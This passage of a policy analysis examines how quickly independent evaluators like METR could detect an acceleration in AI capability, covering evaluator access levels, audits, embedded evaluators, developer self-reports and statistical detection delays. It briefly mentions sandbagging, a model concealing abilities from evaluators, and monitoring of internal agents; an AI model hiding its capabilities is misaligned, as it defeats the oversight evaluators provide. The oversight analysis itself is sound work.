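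The levels are meant to make the EU Code more precise. The Code describes appropriate access as best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and the paper matches one level to each phrase.

Black-box access is usually enough to measure a time horizon, which METR does by running the model on its tasks. The paper's black-box category can also include raw reasoning, early checkpoints and versions without safety training. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had all of these except early checkpoints and still could not determine a horizon. Deeper access could help with a different problem, sandbagging, because further training can sometimes bring out abilities that a model does not otherwise show.

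Choosing the level by the size of the jump is also difficult in practice, because before outside testing only the developer has evidence of how large the jump is. A developer that underestimated its model, or preferred not to attract attention, could offer AL1 when AL2 was appropriate. A safer rule would set the level in advance for every new flagship model.

The paper says that evaluators given one to three weeks can often find only obvious problems, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. This is less of a problem for METR's standard tasks, because they already exist when evaluators get access to the model.

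*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes moving from testing single models to auditing whole companies. Auditors would use non-public information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and would examine how the developer uses AI internally. Four assurance levels describe how much confidence an audit deserves. The paper recommends the lowest level, which corresponds to the best current practice, as a baseline for all frontier developers. Companies closest to the state of the art should soon reach the next level, where auditors rely less on what the company tells them. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this.

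The most relevant idea for tracking acceleration is that audit findings should list their assumptions and expire when those assumptions no longer hold. METR could likewise mark its published time-horizon estimate for a company's best model as out of date once the company had a stronger one in internal use, even if METR could not yet say how strong. Readers would then know that a flat stretch of the plot might be missing recent progress. The company would have to tell METR about the new model and let METR disclose that it exists.

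The paper also warns that auditors depend on the companies that pay them. It recommends disclosing financial ties, setting standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and urgently exploring other ways to pay auditors. The same problem will arise under the Illinois law, because developers hire their own auditors.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from September, comes closest to proposing a regular public series. It recommends that evaluators stay in place continuously and publish a detailed report at least once a quarter. The developer could comment and make narrow redactions, but the evaluators would control the text and say whether a redaction affected their conclusions. Agreements could instead cover a fixed period, but developers might then invite evaluators mainly when they expected good results. That could leave gaps in an acceleration series at the points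 where the pace changed.

The paper's minimum programme covers how internal agents are monitored, the limits on what they can do, and whether models behave as their developers intend, but not the pace of progress. The paper mentions checks on future promises to slow development only as a possible extension. A quarterly report could follow all its recommendations without including a capability measurement.

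### Security, trade secrets and delay

Developers have good reasons to hesitate to give outsiders this much access. Someone with a version of a model that never refuses requests could use it to prepare a cyberattack. Even modest technical details can reveal secrets. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues note, for example, that evaluators could work out parts of a model's architecture from the probabilities it assigns to words.

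The usual technical way to keep a model secure during outside evaluation is to leave it on the developer's servers and let evaluators reach it through a controlled connection. Embedded evaluators can be even safer, because they use company laptops on company premises, while remote evaluators need credentials that someone could steal. I think a controlled connection is secure enough for ordinary time-horizon runs, which need little more than access to the model.

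Trade secrets are harder to protect inside an office. Evaluators may overhear conversations or learn methods that help them later at a rival company, and restricting their laptops can't make them forget what they learned. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest keeping them away from unrelated work, checking what they take out, and making them wait before joining a competitor. US law already makes some senior bank examiners wait a year before working for a bank they examined. The researchers argue that with a waiting period, evaluators might pose less risk than employees who can move straight to a competitor.

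Developers also worry about embarrassing findings and lawsuits. A court once ordered the American bank Capital One to hand over a report that a security consultant had written about a data breach. The paper suggests agreeing in advance on how evaluators will respond to such demands, but says that developers will largely have to accept the risk of bad publicity. That seems right, because an evaluator that could not report unwelcome findings would add little to the developer's own announcements.

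Longer evaluations take up staff time and may delay a release, and the model may still change in the meantime. But evaluators can avoid delaying the launch by testing intermediate checkpoints while training continues. Standard contracts and a staff member responsible for coordination can also save time. A continuous presence saves the most time, because evaluators don't have to negotiate access for each new model.

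Developers can't solve the shortage of evaluators by offering more access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* acknowledges that evaluation organisations may have to take staff away from testing models before release. METR's limited staff probably already delays its published time-horizon measurements, and keeping permanent teams at several companies could delay them further unless it hired more people. Governments and donors would have to pay for more evaluators, and training them would take time.

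### Developers that measure themselves

A developer can also publish its own measurements without giving anyone access. OpenAI started such a series on 6 September 2026 and published the next report 73 days later. That report included agents' success rates from October, such as 46% on tasks of two to four hours, which were at most seven weeks old. By then, METR had not added a new model to its public series for more than six months.

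The November report also describes how much AI the company uses. In October, the median researcher's agents cost about $2,400 a day at OpenAI's public prices, 62% more than in September, according to the Russian news site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). On OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the company has progressed by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch found for the best models since late 2024.

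The difference is about 17%, far smaller than the near doubling METR found at Anthropic. It may not show how much OpenAI has sped up, because OpenAI's figure has a different starting date from Epoch's and the company's internal version of the index may not match the public one. An outside evaluator could settle this by calculating OpenAI's earlier pace in the same way, as METR did at Anthropic.

A more basic weakness of the success rates is that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers give to agents. OpenAI itself points this out, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports. Suppose researchers assigned only two kinds of job, monitoring training runs (79% success) and writing code for serving models (25%). With equal numbers of both, the overall rate would be 52%. If three quarters of the jobs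 were monitoring, the rate would be about 66%, even though the agents were no better.

OpenAI also decides how to count successes. Its September charts left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, according to the newsletter The Rundown AI, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention. If the uncertain cases were mostly failures, the true success rate was lower than the charts showed. The company's researchers were also running more experiments, but they had more computing power, so agents may not have caused the increase. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* similarly says of the November report that more research activity does not by itself show faster scientific progress.

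Outsiders cannot check any of this because the tasks are OpenAI's private work. Readers also cannot correct for bias by assuming that developers always exaggerate, since a company may want to look fast to investors and slow to regulators. Anthropic's public statement in August understated its acceleration. OpenAI could also change its method or stop publishing if the figures became inconvenient.

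OpenAI has proposed that AI laboratories track and publish signs that AI is speeding up the development of its successors. Outside evaluators could use sudden changes in these signs to decide what to investigate. The published data would help most if every company used the same definitions.

### Which instruments would produce a series

The EU Code mainly provides for a check on each model, and the state transparency reports provide one at launch. Neither produces measurements on fixed dates, so the public record would still depend on when developers release models. If a company kept its best model internal for a year, the Code and the reports might add no public evidence about its progress in that time.

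The annual audits in Illinois don't depend on model launches, but they measure compliance. The summaries sent to Illinois and California every three months could cover internal models, but the public doesn't receive them as a series. Embedded evaluators and self-reporting could produce regular public figures, but only as long as the companies choose to continue.

Regular reports can reveal acceleration only if evaluators repeat the same test. An embedded team could run METR's current tasks on the company's best internal model at the end of every quarter and publish the result, or at least the change since the previous quarter. At the current pace, the time horizon nearly doubles each quarter. One or two weeks of work per company each quarter would be a large commitment for METR, but smaller than the 11-week assessment at Anthropic.

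A law could make this permanent without making every internal record public. Illinois and California already expect developers to submit regular summaries of their internal use of models. The states could require each summary to include an independently checked measurement of the developer's best internal model, then publish the highest result without naming the company.

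## How long a change of pace can stay hidden

If AI progress suddenly became twice as fast, and the doubling time fell from four months to two, METR's public series would probably take about nine months to show it. The publication lag, which access before release can remove, would account for less than one of those months. More than half of the nine months would be spent waiting for new models to rise far enough above the old trend to rule out chance.

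The nine months consist mainly of the developer's internal lead, the time needed to tell a change from noise, and the publication lag. The inputs for this figure come from the 2025 and 2026 cases.

| Case | METR's access before release | Developer's control over the text | Publication lag | Usable time horizon? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 15 days | not reported | 0 days | yes, probably too low |
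| GPT-5 | 3 weeks | approval | 0 days | yes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 weeks | approval | 0 days | yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | none reported | none reported | 25 days | yes |
| Gemini 3 Pro | none reported | none reported | 77 days | yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | limited window in March 2026 | not reported | 31 days | only a lower bound |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | yes, length not reported | approval | no usable result to publish | no, three conflicting estimates |
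| GPT-6 Astra | none reported | none reported | 78 days | roughly a work week |
| Internal models at four companies | 4 weeks | removal of non-public information | not released; report 64 days after testing | none published |
| Anthropic's Models 2, 3 and 4 | 11 weeks | redaction | not released; report 7 days after the assessment | no, but an estimate of the change of pace |

Early access let METR publish a time horizon on release day in 2025, but its two most in-depth reviews inside companies in 2026 produced no public time horizon.

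### Telling a change from noise

METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. This is a range of log₂(55 / 8.5) ≈ 2.7 doublings, or about 1.35 on either side of the midpoint on a log scale. With an interval this wide, a new model would have to be about 1.35 doublings above the old trend before a reader could rule out that the model was still on that trend.

With a doubling time of D months, time horizons gain 1/D doublings a month. After a change of pace, new models pull away from the old trend by the difference between the two rates:

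months to detection = 1.35 / (1/D_new − 1/D_old)

If the doubling time falls from four months to two, new models pull ahead of the old trend by a quarter of a doubling each month and move outside the margin after about 5.4 months. If it falls from seven months to four, they pull ahead by only 0.107 doublings a month and take about 12.6 months. An interval half as wide would halve both times.

Some of METR's intervals were wider. A commenter on Shashwat Goel's *How to game the METR plot* (2025) gave the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 as 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, or 3.5 doublings. But most of the extra width was at the top, and only the lower end matters for ruling out a slower trend. The lower end was 1.4 doublings below the estimate for Opus 4.5 and 1.3 below the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, so 1.35 is a fair margin for these models too.

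METR has few long tasks. Its researcher Joel Becker told Lee that one task more or less could therefore have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6, then about 14.5 hours, to something like eight or 20 hours. That is a shift of half a doubling to nearly a whole one. Even at the doubled pace, new models would take two to three and a half months to get that far ahead of the old trend.

Using a longer access window to repeat the same tasks would narrow the interval only slightly. Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen calculated that if runs were independent, an AI would either pass all its runs on a given task or fail them all about 60% of the time. In METR's data this happened 83% of the time, so later runs mostly repeat the first result.

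More tasks of the right length would narrow the interval much more. By the usual square-root rule, halving it takes about four times as many tasks. The larger suite of January 2026 had about twice as many long tasks and nearly halved the upper side of Opus 4.5's interval, a larger reduction than the rule implies.

### Adding the publication lag

OpenAI's early-access models of 2025 had a lag of zero, the median for the models METR measured without that arrangement was 25 days, and Gemini 3 Pro took 77 days. Adding these lags gives the number of months from the change of pace to a published result that shows it:

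| Fall in doubling time | Width of interval | No lag | 25 days | 77 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months to 2 | as for Mythos Preview | 5.4 | 6.2 | 7.9 |
| 4 months to 2 | half as wide | 2.7 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| 7 months to 4 | as for Mythos Preview | 12.6 | 13.4 | 15.1 |
| 7 months to 4 | half as wide | 6.3 | 7.1 | 8.8 |

Removing the median lag shortens the detection delay by 0.8 months in every case. Halving the interval shortens it by 2.7 months for the larger change and 6.3 months for the smaller one. Even a lag of 77 days makes up only a third of the delay in detecting the larger change with the present interval, but it makes up almost half if the interval is halved. Early access therefore becomes more valuable as the tasks get better.

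### How far to trust the numbers

The calculation treats the old trend as known, which makes a change look easier to detect than it is. Kwa and colleagues gave an interval of 166 to 240 days for the long-run doubling time. A change to a four-month doubling time would take 20 months to detect if the old doubling time was 166 days, and 11 months if it was 240 days.

At 5.4 months, the chance of noticing a change is only 50%, because the measured horizon is as likely to fall below the true value as above it. For an 80% chance, the true horizon must be about 1.9 doublings above the old trend, which takes 7.7 months for the larger change and 18 months for the smaller one.

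A reader could use a narrower margin but would get more false alarms. Even with the 95% interval, each model has a 2.5% chance of appearing above an unchanged trend. With six leading models a year, about 14% of years would have at least one false alarm.

Relying on a single model's measurement overstates how long it takes to detect a change of pace, especially a small one. Suppose a new leading model comes out every two months and the measurement errors are independent. A reader who knew when the pace had changed and combined the measurements of all later models could detect the smaller change after ten months, when the fifth model came out. Detecting it from a single model would take 14 months. Either method would detect the larger change after six months.

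Ignoring errors that all models share has the same effect, because those errors don't bias the comparison between old and new models. If half of the variance were shared, the margin would shrink to 0.95 doublings and the larger change would show after 3.8 months. But old models fail nearly all long tasks, so these tasks provide little information about them, and the newest models probably share less of their error with the rest of the trend. Changing the task suite also makes the comparison unfair unless METR remeasures the old models. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

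One past change can be compared with these numbers. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post on the January 2026 update, dates the shift from a seven-month doubling time to one of about 3.5 months to the start of 2024, and notes that Epoch's index sped up at about the same time. The formula gives nine months for that change, or 12.6 if the new doubling time was four months. In March 2025, METR had so few recent models that it could only suggest the trend might have accelerated. After o3's release in April 2025, Kwa and colleagues found only a 0.6% probability that a model would lie so far above the old trend by chance. The release came 12 to 15 months after the change, somewhat later than the formula predicts.

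Detecting one change of pace is easier than showing that the pace keeps rising. METR found that a constant doubling time fitted the models up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking. That test didn't include the later models that people now argue about. Jonas Moss, whom Fithian cites, argued in February 2026 that METR's data can't distinguish between different trajectories.

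### The internal lead

The public can't see a change of pace until the developer releases a model that shows it. OpenAI had a version of GPT-5 at least 28 days before release, Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before its announcement, and METR assumed a 60-day lead for OpenAI in late 2025. A constant lead of two months delays detection by two months but leaves the slope of the measured trend correct.

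A growing lead changes the slope. Suppose the true doubling time is four months. In January the public gets a model that the developer finished two months earlier, and the following January it gets one finished six months earlier. In those 12 months the public has seen only eight months of progress, or two doublings. The doubling time looks like six months. In general,

apparent doubling time = true doubling time × T / (T − growth in lead)

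where T is the time between the releases. If the lead grew by six months in a year, it would completely hide a fall in the doubling time from four months to two. The error can also go the other way. A developer that cut its lead from six months to two would show 16 months of progress in 12, and a steady four-month doubling time would look like three.

Anthropic's lead may have grown. The Indian Express reported that the company finished training Model 2 in July 2026, and it had not released the model by 5 November, at least 97 days later. The six weeks for Mythos Preview are counted from staff use instead of the end of training, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

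The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, said the acceleration is visible only after accounting for internal models. That seems too strong. Without Anthropic's newest models, the estimated pace was already about 1.7 times the old one, and including them raised it to 1.9. Anthropic had published a steeper trend in April 2026, about six months after METR's date for the change. Independent confirmation took another seven months.

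The next table combines all the delays for a fall from four months to two. It also includes a wait for the next model, because a measurement can reveal the change only once there is a new leading model to test. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview, record-setting models came out roughly every two months, which makes the average wait one month. All figures are in months.

| Arrangement | Internal lead | Noise | Wait for next test | Publication | Total |
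|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test after release | 2 | 5.4 | 1 | 0.8 | 9.2 |
| Test before release | 2 | 5.4 | 1 | 0 | 8.4 |
| Test after release, with a longer lead | 6 | 5.4 | 1 | 0.8 | 13.2 |
| Quarterly test of the best internal model | 0 | 5.4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 7.4 |
| The same quarterly test, interval half as wide | 0 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 4.7 |

The EU Code's example of 20 business days would be enough for the pre-release test. A quarterly test would need something like the embedded evaluators that Anthropic has promised. In *AI #197* (December 2026), thezvi discussed an announcement that OpenAI would also allow some form of embedded evaluators. With a lead of two months, a quarterly test saves only about a month over a pre-release test. It helps much more when the lead is long, because its result does not depend on when the developer releases anything.

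OpenAI has also published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested it as a measure of progress, as thezvi notes. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Measuring it doesn't require long tasks or human completion times, so it should be less noisy than a time horizon. But readers can't tell directly from a fall in perplexity how much more work an agent can do, and OpenAI would still decide when to publish the figures.

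### Missing models and plotted dates

If METR skips a model that lies on the trend, the slope between the remaining points stays the same, and readers only have to wait longer for the next measurement. Skipping models well below the leaders matters even less, because the trend leaves them out. *tdko's shortform* pointed out, for example, that the preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro had a horizon less than half as long as o3's.

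If METR leaves models out because they are too strong for its tasks to measure, a steady trend can look like a slowdown followed by a sharp acceleration. Suppose the trend in time horizons doubles every four months, but individual models fall half a doubling above or below it. After six months the trend has gained 1.5 doublings, but METR can't measure the strongest model and publishes a result only for one that is half a doubling below the trend. The published series has therefore gained one doubling, for an apparent doubling time of six months. Six months later, METR has longer tasks and measures a model half a doubling above the trend. The series has risen by 2.5 doublings in those six months, for an apparent doubling time of 2.4 months.

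A lower bound causes a similar problem. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra 149 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If Astra's time horizon was 40 hours and Mythos Preview's was 16 hours, the doubling time between them was 3.7 months. But 16 hours was only a lower bound for Mythos Preview, and if its true horizon was 25 hours, the doubling time was seven months.

The choice of date matters most when two models are close together. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 61 days after it released Opus 4.6, but its staff had an early version after 19 days. If the horizon rose from 12 hours to 17, dating Mythos Preview by its announcement gives a doubling time of four months. Dating it by staff access, while still dating Opus 4.6 by its release, gives little more than one month. The error is much smaller in a trend fitted to many models. Moving one point by 42 days is equivalent to changing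 its horizon by about a third of a doubling, which is well within the noise.

Comparing different periods can also make the pace of growth appear to change, as may have happened with the UK AI Security Institute's two estimates. For METR's series, Poleg gives a fitted doubling time of about 188 days for all models and 129 days since 2023.

The 80% horizon helps check whether a change in the 50% horizon is real. From 2019 to early 2025 it doubled every 204 days, almost the same as the 50% horizon. But from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 the 50% horizon doubled in about 100 days, while Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models, according to The Decoder. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed the same difference for later models, and one noted that some METR staff suspected noise in the recent 50% results. A real acceleration could appear first at 50%, if models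 started to solve hard tasks occasionally, but a change that appears only in the noisier 50% series is weaker evidence of one.

Developers can distort the time-horizon series without meaning to. Goel pointed out that in 2025 the best models' horizons lay between one and four hours, where METR had only 14 tasks, many of them hacking contests and machine-learning exercises. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours but none of the six that take two to four, most of which were hacking contests. METR's curve therefore put its horizon at 59 minutes. Training on such contests could have lengthened the measured horizon considerably with little improvement in other work.

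### Are all doublings equally hard?

Like METR's formula, the calculation assumes that every doubling of task time is an equal step for an AI. In their re-analysis, Fithian and Nguyen replaced METR's straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve f, the same for all AIs, that could rise at different speeds but never fall:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

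Here α is the AI's ability, and p, t and β have the same roles as in METR's formula. Five times, the researchers fitted the curve to four fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest. The curve predicted better than a straight line on all 12 of their measures.

A hypothetical example shows how much the nearly flat stretch between two and 30 minutes could matter. Suppose each doubling of task time adds one unit of difficulty above 30 minutes but only a quarter of a unit below. An AI series that gains one unit of ability every four months would go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one in about three months. The next tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to five hours, would take 13 months.

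This distortion has little effect on METR's published horizons. When Fithian and Nguyen plotted each AI's ability α directly and rescaled it to METR's plot, the two series were almost identical. METR's straight line uses results from the whole suite, so one flat stretch has little influence on it. The plot therefore seems to track ability well, even where its hours are not literally correct. For the strongest AIs, the straight line and the flexible curve also gave nearly the same results.

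*BRIDGE* (2026) found that a straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time explained 81% of the variation among METR's tasks. This is compatible with the flat stretch, which covers only about four of the nearly 17 doublings between the shortest task (one second) and the longest (30 hours). The line can therefore fit well overall and still be wrong in the range that the leading models are passing through.

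Errors in the human completion times can have the same effect. For the 2024 models, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 143 days on METR's tasks but around 70 days on SWE-bench Verified. They suspected that the SWE-bench time estimates were too low for the easiest tasks, which would make the weaker models' horizons look too short and the later improvement look too large.

The relation between task length and difficulty could change again on tasks longer than 30 hours, which Kinniment and colleagues began to cover in November. If difficulty rose only half as fast there, models improving at a steady pace would appear to go from a four-month doubling time to a two-month one. If difficulty rose twice as fast, the measurements would not show a real doubling of the pace. METR's straight line would probably reduce this distortion less than it did between two and 30 minutes, because the best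 models solve nearly all the shorter tasks and can be distinguished only by their results on the long ones.

METR could guard against this by plotting ability next to the time horizon, as Fithian and Nguyen suggest for cases where the hours are in doubt. If the horizon bent upwards but ability did not, the tasks would probably be the cause.
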